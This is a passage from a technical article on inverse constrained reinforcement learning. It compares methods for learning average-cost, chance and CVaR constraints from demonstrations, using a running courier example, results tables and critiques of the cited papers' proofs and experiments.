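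The theorem also covers only behaviour, not the constraint. The cost in the proof amounts to the rule "earn no more than the demonstrator did", which fits the courier's trips perfectly. With a budget of 3, it assigns a cost of about 4.17 to the toll road and 2.5 to the slow road, which again permits the toll road on 30% of trips. But in a town with a free road that earned 10, the same rule would limit use of the free road too. The practical algorithm has no proof of convergence, because it uses the mixture in place of the lowest-cost policy, though Gaurav and colleagues report that it still converged in their experiments.

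### Scaling the cost and the budget together

The user can fix the budget without knowing the true one because only its ratio to the cost matters. For any positive number $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t k\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le k\,d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The two limits allow the same policies, so the same policy is best under both. A toll of 10 euros with a budget of 3 leads to the same trips as a toll of 5 with a budget of 1.50, and no number of recordings can tell them apart. The same is true of a chance constraint, because $kC$ exceeds $kd$ exactly when $C$ exceeds $d$. The ambiguity is harmless when the agent moves to a new environment, because the two limits allow the same policies there too.

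The argument assumes that the learned cost can take any value, as Gaurav and colleagues say in a footnote. But their network ends in a sigmoid, which keeps the cost of each step between 0 and 1, so the choice of budget matters. The courier makes one decision per trip, so the learned cost of the toll road can't exceed 1. With a budget of 0.3 or less, the learner can still match her 30%. With a budget of 0.5, the cost reaches its cap and the learned policy takes the toll road on half of all trips. With a budget of 1 or more, the limit has no effect and the agent always takes the toll road.

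In their own tests on two grids, raising the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and then 5.99 made the learned constraint mark more cells as costly and move further from the true one. This happened because the demonstrator's episodes could incur more cost before reaching the budget.

They chose a budget of 0.99 for the grids to rule out any cell with a cost of 1. That would work if the limit applied to every episode, but an average of 0.99 permits a policy that enters one such cell in 99% of episodes. They tried two budgets for each of the other simulated tasks: 30 and 50 for balancing a pole on a cart, and 5 and 15 for the robots. The thesis reprints the scores but lists different budgets for the cart tasks and one of the robots, so it is unclear which budgets produced the scores.

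Gaurav describes another, less harmless ambiguity. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the cost of each step changes the episode's discounted total by $-\Phi(s_0)$, because all the other terms cancel. Lowering the budget by the average of $\Phi(s_0)$ then restores the original limit. The learned costs can therefore be quite different from the true costs and still impose the same limit. But the correction depends on where episodes start, so the two limits may no longer be equivalent if the agent later starts from different states.

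### Tests of the average-cost method

In 2022, Gaurav and colleagues tested their method on two seven-by-seven grids, two cart-and-pole tasks and two simulated robots that must not go backwards past a line. They compared it with two other methods. One is a hard-constraint method based on a feasibility function (cited as Malik and colleagues, 2021). The other is an adapted imitation-learning method that trains a classifier to separate the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's and uses its output as the cost. Each dataset contained 50 trajectories. The constraint error in the table is the mean squared difference between the learned and true costs over a grid of states and actions. The behaviour distance measures how far the agent's pattern of visits to states and actions would have to shift to match the demonstrator's. Lower is better for both measures. Each figure is an average over five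 runs.

| Task | Error, imitation | Error, hard constraint | Error, average-cost | Distance, imitation | Distance, hard constraint | Distance, average-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Cart, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| Cart, stay in middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |
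| Ant robot | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 8.02 | 9.50 | 6.84 |
| HalfCheetah robot | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 14.38 | 7.50 | 10.16 |

The average-cost method had the lowest constraint error on all six tasks. It also came closest to the demonstrator's behaviour on five, but on grid B and the move-right cart task its lead over the imitation method was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that the hard-constraint method did badly because its original tests used only simple constraints and it may need careful tuning. The two cart tasks probably also put it at a disadvantage, because their episodes can start inside the costly region, so the demonstrations can contain violations that a hard constraint can't explain.

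The learned constraints were accurate partly because the researchers told the network where to look. For the two robots, the only input to the cost function was the coordinate that the true constraint depends on. In a later chapter of the thesis, Gaurav gave the network every input. The learned cost no longer resembled a line that the robot must not cross, and the behaviour distance rose from 2.49 to 2.95 for the ant and from 3.43 to 5.20 for the HalfCheetah. (He used a different set-up there, so these distances are not comparable with those in the table.)

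The method also worked with some randomness. On grid A, Gaurav and colleagues made moves slip in a random direction 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. A slip rate of 10% reduced the constraint error from 0.08 to 0.02, which they attribute to the demonstrator visiting more states. At 50%, the error was back to 0.08, and the behaviour distance was 1.29, up from 0.36 without slips.

A more realistic test used recordings of German highway traffic. From about 100 trajectories in one scene, the method learned that a car travelling at 20 metres per second should stay roughly 60 to 80 metres behind the car in front, measured centre to centre. At 40 metres per second, the distance was between 125 and 150 metres. The true constraint is unknown, so the researchers could check only that the result was sensible. The experiment also barely tests a limit on average cost, because the budget for a whole episode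 is 0.1, while one fully forbidden step at the start costs 1.

Gaurav and colleagues assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. If she doesn't, they expect the method to find a different constraint that makes her behaviour look optimal. A courier who meant to take the toll road on 20% of trips, but took it on another 10% because she misread the signs, would seem to have a larger budget than she does.

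### From an average to a probability

A limit on the average cost does not directly control how often episodes go over budget. The thesis includes a chapter on chance constraints, which Gaurav listed in May 2025 as pending submission to a conference. He specifies the share of episodes that must stay within budget, so his 0.7 means that up to 30% of episodes may go over ($\delta = 0.3$).

Gaurav first asks whether the average-cost method can do the job with a smaller budget. He proves that, if costs are never negative,

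$$\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \delta\, d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(C(\tau) > d\big) \le \delta .$$

Every episode over budget costs more than $d$, so the average cost is at least $d$ times the share of such episodes. If the average is no more than $\delta d$, that share can't exceed $\delta$. For example, keeping the average cost at or below 2 ensures that the chance of exceeding 20 is at most 10%. Gaurav attributes the bound to Chebyshev, but most textbooks name it after Markov.

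The bound is usually very loose. It is exact only when 10% of episodes cost 20 and the rest cost nothing. If costs follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2, the chance of reaching 20 is about 0.005%, which is about 2,200 times smaller than the bound. For this distribution, the average could be as high as 8.7 and the chance would still be about 10%. If the cost comes from 100 independent steps, each with a 2% chance of costing 1, the average is again 2 but the chance of reaching 20 is less than one in ten trillion.

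The reverse implication also fails. With a budget of 20 and a tolerated rate of 10%, a demonstrator whose episodes cost 19 in 95% of cases and 100 in the other 5% stays within the limit. Her average cost is about 23, more than eleven times the translated budget of 2. A learner using the translated budget would conclude that she had broken the limit, even if it knew the true cost.

The learner doesn't know the true cost, which weakens the translation further. Since the learned cost can shrink in proportion to the budget, a smaller budget need not make the agent more cautious. Suppose the courier's rule is to spend more than 3 euros on at most 30% of trips. The translated budget is 0.9, and the constraint step gives the toll road a cost of 3, because 30% of 3 is 0.9. The learned policy then takes the toll road on 30% of trips, exactly as it would under the original budget. No trip's learned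 cost exceeds 3, so the chance constraint holds, but only for the learned cost. The agent still pays the real toll as often as the courier did.

Small budgets also make training harder. Gaurav built a grid in which the forbidden region overlaps the area where episodes start, so some violations are unavoidable. A budget of 0.99 and a tolerated rate of 40% translate to an average-cost budget of 0.396. With that budget, the average-cost method failed to recover the constraint.

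### Learning the chance constraint directly

Gaurav's second method, which he calls inverse probabilistic constraint learning, keeps the same loop but replaces the average with a probability. The policy step maximises reward subject to $P_\pi(C(\tau) > d) \le \delta$. The constraint step solves

$$\max_c \; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; P_{\pi}\big(C(\tau) > d\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\pi_E}\big(C(\tau) > d\big) \le \delta .$$

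It looks for a cost under which the learner's past policies go over budget as often as possible while the demonstrator does so in at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes.

The designer has to choose the allowed probability; the method does not learn it. In the courier example, if the designer enters 30%, the learner gives the toll road a cost above the budget, and the agent takes it on 30% of trips. At 50%, the toll road's cost is still above the budget, but the agent takes it on half of all trips. At 20%, the learner can't give the toll road a cost above the budget, because the courier takes it on more than 20% of her trips. The constraint disappears, and the agent takes the toll road every time. A designer who enters a low rate to be safe can therefore end up with a less cautious agent. The average-cost method, with a small enough budget, recovers the 30% from the recordings alone, because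 it can adjust the size of the cost. With a limit on the share of episodes over budget, the size of the cost can't compensate for a wrong rate, because only whether an episode goes over budget matters.

Gaurav's highway experiment points the same way. With a tolerated rate of 50%, the region that the learner forbade overlapped the recorded driving. With a rate of 10%, it retreated until there was no overlap. He describes the second result as closer to a hard constraint, which is true of the rule, but the rule covers less ground. (He also fitted one set of cart demonstrations with three different rates, and each gave a different constraint with similar behaviour.)

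Gaurav claims that this loop, like the average-cost one, converges to the demonstrator's behaviour if the number of policies is finite and each step finds an exact solution. The designer would also have to enter the right rate, as the courier example shows. Even then, the proof has a gap, so convergence for the chance constraint remains unproven. To show that the loop can't stop early, the proof substitutes a constant cost so high that every episode exceeds the budget. The constraint step would not allow this cost, because the demonstrator's episodes would exceed the budget too. The corresponding step for the average limit avoids this problem by scaling the cost so that the demonstrator stays exactly on budget.

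### Making a probability trainable

A neural network learns by following gradients, and the share of episodes over budget has no useful gradient. A small change in the cost of an episode usually leaves it on the same side of the budget, so the share doesn't move. Gaurav writes the probability of staying within budget as the average of an indicator that is 1 when $C \le d$ and 0 otherwise, and then replaces the indicator with a smooth curve:

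$$h(C) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{C - d}{\sqrt{(C-d)^2 + \varepsilon}} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The curve is close to 1 well below the budget, close to 0 well above it, and exactly one half at the budget. The gradient with respect to the weights $\phi$ of the cost network is

$$\nabla_\phi P(C \le d) \approx -\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_\phi C}{\big((C-d)^2+\varepsilon\big)^{3/2}}\right].$$

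The denominator gives most of the influence to episodes near the budget. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an episode one unit away from the budget has about a thousandth of the influence of one exactly on it. A logistic curve with the same slope at the budget would have a gradient more than 100,000 times smaller than this one at that distance, which is why Gaurav chose the algebraic form. Even so, a few episodes near the budget may determine most of an update, whereas under an average limit every episode contributes.

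The policy step also needs a gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and Gaurav's formula for it has a mistake. One term accounts for how the policy changes the probability of each trajectory, and another for how it changes the cost through the actions it picks. A trajectory already includes its actions, so the second term counts part of the same effect again. With a single continuous action this only doubles the gradient, but over many steps it could give too much weight to an action's immediate cost.

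The rest of the algorithm is the same as in the average-cost version. It trains the normalising flow, builds the mixture of past policies and uses fixed penalties in both steps. It stops when the agent's behaviour is close enough to the demonstrator's or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

### Experiments with a chance constraint

Gaurav compared the translated budget with the direct method on four tasks, again with five runs each. He also tested a method designed for CVaR limits, which belongs with the methods for limits on the worst episodes. The demonstrations came from the same kind of constrained solver that the learner uses. The table gives the share of episodes that went over budget according to the learned cost. This share should be no higher than the tolerated rate.

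| Task | Tolerated rate | Over budget, translated | Over budget, direct | Error, translated | Error, direct | Distance, translated | Distance, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 40% | 14% | 28% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Cart | 30% | 5% | 29% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 4.86 | 3.10 |
| Ant robot | 30% | 15% | 28% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 3.67 | 2.75 |
| HalfCheetah robot | 50% | 28% | 39% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 7.33 | 6.62 |

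The direct method used more of the tolerated rate on every task, came closer to the demonstrator's behaviour on all four, and had a lower constraint error on three. Gaurav concludes that the translated budget makes the agent more conservative than necessary. The looseness of Markov's inequality would produce this pattern, but so would shrinking the learned cost. If the learner scales down the cost to fit a smaller budget, fewer episodes exceed the original budget under the learned cost, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. The results table doesn't include how often each agent went over budget under the true cost, which is needed to separate the two explanations.

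Several of the differences in behaviour are also small compared with the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, for example, the translated method's distance was 7.33 with a spread of 5.46, against 6.62 for the direct method. The methods also used different solvers for the policy step, and Gaurav acknowledges that the solver affects this score.

He writes that both methods always satisfied the chance constraint, but only the averages did. On the ant, the direct method kept 72% of episodes within budget on average, just above the required 70%, with a spread of 32 percentage points. The spread could not be so large if all five runs had stayed above 70%, so at least one must have fallen short. By the same calculation, the direct method failed at least once on the cart, and the translated method failed at least once on the grid and at least once on the HalfCheetah. Someone who trains a single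 agent gets the result of one run, not the average, so the method doesn't yet control the violation rate reliably, even by its own measure of cost.

### Penalties in place of limits

*Making human-like trade-offs in constrained environments by learning from demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) allows for violations without setting a budget. According to Gaurav and colleagues, it extends the maximum-entropy model to learn a constraint value for behaviour, which it adds to the known reward as a penalty. Trajectories with high constraint values become less likely but never impossible, so the method can still learn a constraint that the recordings occasionally violate. This handles accidents more simply than a chance constraint, and the designer doesn't have to choose a tolerated violation rate.

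The drawback is that the rate of violations then depends on the reward. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta = 1$, a penalty of about 4.85 on the toll road reproduces the courier's 30%. If urgent parcels raise the reward of the toll road from 10 to 12, an agent with this penalty takes it on 76% of trips. If the reward falls to 8, the agent takes it on about 5%. An agent with the average budget, or with a 30% chance constraint, takes the toll road on 30% of trips in both cases, because the toll road is still the better road and the limit hasn't changed.

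Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on the courier. If she would willingly pay the toll for an urgent parcel, the penalty predicts her behavior better than a budget does. If her employer checks her average spending every month, she has a limit. Recordings made under one set of rewards fit both a penalty and a limit, but recordings from a week of urgent parcels could help to tell them apart, because a courier with a fixed limit would still keep to 30%.

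## A limit on the worst episodes

A courier with an average budget of 3 euros a trip may spend 3 euros every time, or nothing on 99 trips and 300 euros on the hundredth. Both patterns satisfy a limit on the average and a chance constraint that allows 1% of trips to go over budget, but many people would refuse the second. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that human demonstrators are often risk-averse, so an agent can't reproduce their behaviour unless its own policy is sensitive to rare, severe outcomes.

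A small maze in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a learner that matches only averages would misread such a demonstrator. The cost budget is 5, and two paths lead to the goal. The long path always costs 4. The short path usually costs 2, but it costs 20 in the 10% of episodes when it is guarded, and the agent can't tell in advance whether it is. The short path costs 3.8 on average, so an agent that limits its average cost takes it and earns more reward. A demonstrator who limits the average cost of her worst 5% of episodes takes the long path, because that average would be 20 on the short one.

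Suppose a learner sees the demonstrator's recordings and assumes that she limits her average cost to 5. To explain her choice, it must overestimate the cost of the short path, for example by raising the guard's cost from 20 to just above 32. The learned costs fit the recordings but lead to the wrong choice in a maze where the guard appears in 5% of episodes. The short path there has an average learned cost of about 3.5, so the agent takes it. The demonstrator would still refuse it, because the guarded episodes would make up her entire worst 5%. She would accept the short path only if the guard appeared in fewer than about 0.8% of episodes, while the agent accepts it at rates up to just under 10%.

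### The worst tenth and the violation rate

Xu and Liu define CVaR by reweighting episodes. Imagine an adversary who can make any episode more frequent, up to $1/\alpha$ times its normal probability, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. CVaR is the highest average cost the adversary can produce:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[w(\tau)\,C(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w(\tau) \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[w(\tau)] = 1 .$$

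With a tail fraction of 10%, the adversary can make an episode up to ten times as likely. Its best choice is to put all the probability on the highest-cost tenth of episodes, so the result is their average cost.

By this definition, a CVaR limit implies a chance constraint. Suppose a policy's CVaR at a tail fraction of 10% is within the budget $d$, but more than 10% of its episodes, a share $q$, each cost more than $d$. The adversary can give each of these episodes a weight of $1/q$, which is below the maximum of 10, and give the rest zero. The reweighted average is then the average cost of the over-budget episodes, which is more than $d$. CVaR is at least as high as this average, so it also exceeds $d$, a contradiction. Keeping the mean of the worst 10% within budget therefore keeps the violation rate at or below 10%.

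A policy can meet a chance constraint without meeting the corresponding CVaR limit. In the maze, the short path goes over budget in exactly 10% of episodes, so it meets a chance constraint with a tolerated rate of 10%. But the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of 20, four times the budget. The short path would meet the CVaR limit only if the guard appeared in fewer than about 1.7% of episodes. A demonstrator with a tail fraction of 10% may therefore go over budget in far fewer than 10% of episodes, so her violation rate is a poor guide to her tail fraction.

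CVaR also fits between the two limits that Gaurav connected with Markov's inequality. If costs are never negative, the adversary can multiply the average by at most $1/\delta$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \delta d \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C) \le d \;\Longrightarrow\; P(C > d) \le \delta .$$

A designer who wants to guarantee a violation rate can therefore use a CVaR limit, which is less restrictive than the reduced average budget and still accounts for the size of violations.

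### Training a policy against the tail

Xu and Liu's algorithm, uncertainty-aware ICRL, keeps the usual loop but changes both steps. The policy step maximises reward plus causal entropy, subject to

$$\rho_\alpha\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon , \qquad c(s,a) = 1 - \zeta_\theta(s,a),$$

where $\rho_\alpha$ is a risk measure, $\epsilon$ is the budget and $\zeta_\theta$ is the learned feasibility function. In the experiments, $\rho_\alpha$ is always CVaR. Because the risk measure applies only to the costs, the agent can be cautious about violations without also being cautious about reward.

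To compute CVaR, the agent needs the whole distribution of future costs. Let $Z(s)$ be the random total cost from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies the distributional Bellman equation,

$$Z(s) \overset{D}{=} c(s,A) + \gamma Z(S'),$$

where $A$ is the random action, $S'$ is the random next state, and the symbol means that the two sides have the same distribution. An ordinary Bellman equation would average both sides and lose the spread.

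A neural network represents $Z(s)$ by 64 quantiles, the cost levels that given shares of episodes stay below. Quantile regression trains the network to estimate them. For example, the estimate of the 90% quantile moves up by 0.9 units when a sampled cost is above it and down by 0.1 units when one is below, so it settles where 10% of samples are higher. CVaR at a tail fraction of 25% is then roughly the average of the 16 highest quantiles.

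The agent improves its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. It weighs how much better than usual an action is for reward against $\lambda$ times how much worse it is for cost. The cost part is

$$A^c_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\eta)^k \Big[c_{t+k} + \gamma\,\rho_\alpha\big(Z(s_{t+k+1})\big) - \rho_\alpha\big(Z(s_{t+k})\big)\Big].$$

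The setting $\eta$ affects how much the update accounts for risk. If $\eta$ were 1, the risk terms would cancel in pairs, leaving the cost the agent incurred minus $\rho_\alpha(Z(s_t))$, a term that doesn't depend on the chosen action. Averaged over many episodes, that update would be risk-neutral. Xu and Liu set $\eta$ to 0.9 or 0.95, so the update largely averages over randomness in roughly the next 10 to 20 steps and applies CVaR mainly to randomness further ahead. An agent that chose its path one step before the guard would mostly learn from the average cost of 3.8.

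The pseudocode also adjusts $\lambda$ by comparing the average cost with the budget, without applying the risk measure, so the algorithm enforces its stated constraint only approximately. As printed, the rule lowers $\lambda$ when the cost is too high, which is presumably a sign error.

Xu and Liu support the use of cost distributions with a proposition that breaks down the entropy of these distributions into the randomness of the costs, the discount factor and the transitions. But the proof replaces the random next state with an average over next states. If each state has a fixed cost, the resulting equation gives no spread, even when the transitions are random. The training rule samples the next state, so the flaw affects the proposition but not the algorithm.

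### Filling the gaps between recordings

The other change concerns epistemic uncertainty. While the agent explores, it reaches states that neither the demonstrations nor its earlier trajectories cover, and the feasibility function has to guess whether they are allowed. To measure its ignorance, Xu and Liu use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and so produces many slightly different networks. If $p_m$ is the feasibility that network $m$ assigns to an unfamiliar trajectory and $H$ is entropy, the mutual information between the network's weights and the true label is approximately

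$$H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m] .$$

The mutual information is large when individual networks are confident but disagree. If half of them predict a probability of 90% and half predict 10%, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If every network predicts 50%, the mutual information is zero.

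To reduce the mutual information, Xu and Liu add the second entropy to the training objective as a bonus. They treat the first entropy as independent of the weights and try to reduce it by adding data. But with dropout, both entropies come from the same predictions, so the first also changes with the weights. The bonus alone rewards a network that predicts 50% for every unfamiliar trajectory. Such a network's predictions agree across dropout samples, but they don't show where the constraint lies.

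The additional data come from a generative flow network, which learns a flow for each state and action so that the amount entering a state equals the amount leaving it. The network picks actions in proportion to their flow. One network learns from the demonstrations and another from the agent's own trajectories. Each receives a reward of 1 when an episode ends in a state where a recorded episode ended, and 0 otherwise. If two recorded routes cross in the middle of a grid, the network can join the first half of each to the second half of the other, which turns two routes into four. The learner adds trajectories from the first network to the demonstrations and those from the second to the behaviour whose feasibility it lowers.

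Using the generated trajectories as data assumes that routes similar to the demonstrator's are also allowed, because the trajectories contain no new observations of her. That assumption is often reasonable, but the reward depends only on where an episode ends, so a generated shortcut through a forbidden area could end at the right place and enter the data as permitted behaviour. The method relies on the flow network to stay close to the recorded routes.

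### Results in noisy grids and robots

Xu and Liu tested the method in three seven-by-seven grids where a random action replaced the agent's choice 1% or 0.1% of the time. They compared it with four baselines: an imitation-learning method, a binary classifier, the hard-constraint method of Anwar and colleagues, and a version of that method that learns a distribution over feasibility. At 1% noise, the new method violated the true constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of episodes, while the best baseline on each grid did so in 33%, 19% and 45%. At 0.1% noise, the rates were 9%, 7% and 38% for the new method and 19%, 11% and 52% for the best baselines.

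These are clear improvements. At 0.1% noise, a 15-step episode contains a random action only about 1.5% of the time, so most of the violations must come from a wrong constraint or a poor policy. The grids therefore test how well the method learns the constraint more than how well it handles random actions.

The five simulated robots moved with Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1, and each was barred from moving past a line. In the table, the reward counts only what the agent earned before its first violation, and each figure is an average over four runs. The best baseline is the one of the four that did best on each column's measure, so it may differ between columns.

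| Robot | Risk level | Violations, new method | Violations, best baseline | Reward, new method | Reward, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.25 | 7% | 29% | 1,714 | 615 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 42% | 29% | 1,314 | 965 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 400 | 222 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 86% | 88% | 177 | 106 |
| Pendulum | 0.25 | 52% | 87% | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The new method earned the most reward on all five robots, although its lead on the ant and the pendulum was smaller than the variation between runs. Its violation rate was clearly lower on only two robots, and three baselines violated the constraint less often on the ant. Xu and Liu note that the swimmer is hard to control safely even when the agent has the true constraint, because its body moves forward easily and the forbidden region lies in front of it.

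The risk levels suggest that the gains came from concentrating on bad outcomes. In Xu and Liu's formula, the level is a tail fraction, so 0.95 means averaging over the worst 95% of episodes. With non-negative costs, that average is at most about 5% above the ordinary mean. Only HalfCheetah and the pendulum used a level that concentrates on bad outcomes, and violations fell sharply only on those two robots. Five robots are too few to confirm this, and if the code instead treats 0.95 as the worst 5%, the pattern suggests the opposite.

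Xu and Liu also ran the method without the risk measure and without the generated data. Both reduced versions generally beat the baselines. The full method did much better than the version without generated data on HalfCheetah, the ant and the walker, but only slightly better on the swimmer and the pendulum. Xu and Liu attribute this to problem size, since a fixed number of recordings covers the pendulum's 4 observed quantities better than the ant's 113. Generated data therefore seem to matter most on large problems, and the risk measure probably accounts for most of the gain on the pendulum. The size of each contribution is uncertain because Xu and Liu plot these comparisons as training curves and don't tabulate the final values.

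Another experiment isolates the effect of the risk measure better by giving the agents the true constraint, so they don't have to infer it. With a tail fraction of 25%, the agent violated the constraint less often than a risk-neutral version in most cases, though it sometimes became too cautious to earn much reward. In the grids, agents using the distributional method stayed further from forbidden cells than agents trained with a standard Lagrangian method. This is good evidence that attention to the tail helps an agent handle noise, but not that it helps a learner infer a constraint.

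The evidence for the generated data is weaker. Maps of the learned grid constraints show that the hard-constraint method forbade cells unnecessarily and the new method did not, but the two methods also differ in their risk measure.

Xu and Liu also tested the method in a simulator based on recorded highway traffic, with a speed limit of 40 metres per second and noise in the car's controls. The method earned the highest reward with a low violation rate. The imitation method violated the limit least but drove too cautiously to earn much reward. In several tasks, more noise didn't lead to worse results. Xu and Liu suggest this is because small amounts of noise are too small for the network to detect.

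### A risk attitude that the designer chooses

The constraint step updates only the feasibility function. The designer sets the risk level and the budget, and the experiments used different risk levels for different robots. The method therefore assumes a risk attitude instead of measuring the demonstrator's.

The demonstrators may not have had the assumed attitude to risk either. The paper's public code, which the GitHub user Jasonxu1225 published as *Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, includes instructions for making demonstrations by training an agent with a standard Lagrangian method under the true constraint and then recording it. That method limits the average cost. If Xu and Liu made all their demonstrations this way, their experiments show that a cautious learner can do well with recordings of a risk-neutral demonstrator, which is useful, but they don't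 test the claim that risk-averse demonstrators need a risk-sensitive learner.

The tiny budget weakens the test further. Xu and Liu set it to $10^{-8}$ because perfect compliance is hard in random environments. When costs are non-negative, CVaR at a tail fraction of 25% is between one and four times the mean. With a budget this close to zero, a CVaR limit and an average limit therefore allow almost the same policies, and both are nearly hard constraints. If each forbidden step had an undiscounted cost of 1, either limit would allow a violation in at most one episode in 100 million.

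The benefit of CVaR in these experiments must then come from how it guides training. If 10% of episodes from a given state later incur a cost of 1, the mean future cost is 0.1 but CVaR at 25% is 0.4, so the agent gets a stronger cost signal.

A larger budget would make the choice of tail fraction matter more. Suppose we run the average-cost loop of Gaurav and colleagues on the courier's trips, with CVaR in place of the average and a budget of 3. She takes the toll road on 30% of trips. With a tail fraction of 50%, the worst 50 of every 100 trips include 30 toll trips and 20 free ones, so the toll road's cost can rise to 5 before she exceeds the budget. The agent then takes the toll road on 30% of trips, as she does. With a tail fraction of 40%, the cost rises to 4 and the agent behaves the same way. But with a tail fraction of 30% or less, all her worst trips are toll trips, so the learner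 can't set the cost above 3. No trip then exceeds the budget, so the limit has no effect and the agent always takes the toll road.

The recordings don't show whether the tail fraction is 40% or 100%. Too small a tail fraction removes the limit, just as too low a tolerated rate does in Gaurav's chance-constraint method. Some methods try to estimate the demonstrator's attitude to risk directly, which requires a different model of her behaviour.

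### A comparison with the chance-constraint method

Gaurav ran Xu and Liu's method on the same four tasks as his own method for chance constraints, but replaced its limit on CVaR with a limit on a percentile of the cost. Requiring the 70th percentile to stay within budget is the same as a chance constraint with a tolerated violation rate of 30%, so both methods had the same target. As in his other comparisons, lower constraint error and behaviour distance are better. Each figure is an average over five runs.

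| Task | Error, chance-constraint method | Error, Xu and Liu's method | Distance, chance-constraint method | Distance, Xu and Liu's method | Over budget, Xu and Liu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 4.07 | 100% |
| Cart | 0.17 | 0.59 | 3.10 | 3.04 | 0% |
| Ant | 0.13 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 3.20 | 100% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.08 | 0.31 | 6.62 | 13.08 | 100% |

Xu and Liu's method had the larger constraint error on every task. On three of them, every episode went over budget when measured with the cost the method had learned, although the tolerated rates were between 30% and 50%. Gaurav suggests that the method may have done badly because it was designed for CVaR.

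Another possible cause is the way each method sets the scale of the costs. Gaurav's constraint step penalises any cost function that puts the demonstrator over budget too often. Xu and Liu's has no such term, so their learned costs may be too large for the budget. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 0.2 at every step of a long episode adds up to about 20, over the budget of 15 for the two robots.

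The comparison also favours Gaurav's method in other ways. The demonstrations came from a solver that enforces the same kind of chance constraint that his method assumes. He ran Xu and Liu's method with different settings from theirs. For HalfCheetah, he used a tenth of their learning rate for the policy and a much larger constraint network. The results show that Xu and Liu's method doesn't transfer easily to chance constraints with a substantial budget, but they give little evidence of how well it handles CVaR limits.

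### What newer solvers change

Every round of ICRL depends on the policy step, where risk-averse agents are prone to failures that can mislead the learner. McCarthy and colleagues trained agents in the guarded maze to keep the worst 5% of episodes within the budget of 5. An existing risk-averse algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic, settled on the long path in only six of ten runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time, and in three of ten when it appeared 10% of the time. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to timid exploration, caused by overestimating the cost of the long path.

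A stuck agent would corrupt the inference inside an ICRL loop. The constraint step would compare the demonstrator's trip along the long path with an agent waiting in a corner, and raise the cost of the corner. It would learn nothing about the guarded path, because the agent never goes there.

Their remedy is to use a separate policy for exploration. Several cost networks and two reward networks learn in parallel, and the differences between their estimates indicate where the agent is ignorant. During training, the agent shifts its actions towards those with a high optimistic estimate of reward and a low optimistic estimate of CVaR. The policy it finally deploys remains risk-averse. With this change, the agent found the long path in 100% of runs at the 15% guard rate and 80% at the 10% rate. (McCarthy and colleagues also placed a small bonus along the long path for all agents, because early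 versions did not explore it enough.)

The gains elsewhere were modest. In a building-energy simulator with random power cuts, both risk-averse methods kept the average over the worst 5% of episodes at about 700, within the budget of 720. The new exploration method raised the reward from about −1,418 to −1,299. A risk-neutral agent earned −606, but even its average over all episodes exceeded the budget. On a harder navigation task, both risk-averse methods exceeded the budget of 10, averaging 11.4 and 12.7 over the worst 25% of episodes.

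Apart from the difficulty of exploration, a solver can converge to the wrong answer, because the penalised problem that a Lagrangian method solves may not have the same solution as the original one. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) proves that its version is exact under certain conditions, and notes that earlier work on CVaR limits for whole episodes, including Chow and colleagues', has no comparable result. A central condition is that some policy stays strictly within the limit. A budget of almost zero, like Xu and Liu's, leaves hardly any room for such a policy.

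However, the proof applies to a limit on the CVaR over individual steps, weighted by how often the policy visits them, whereas Xu and Liu's constraint covers whole episodes. Suppose there are ten episodes of ten steps, and 10 of the 100 steps each have a cost of 1. The worst 10% of steps have an average cost of 1, however they are distributed. But the worst episode has a total cost of 1 if each episode contains one of these steps, and 10 if a single episode contains all of them. A demonstrator who guards against disastrous episodes cares about this difference, but a limit on the worst steps treats both cases the same.

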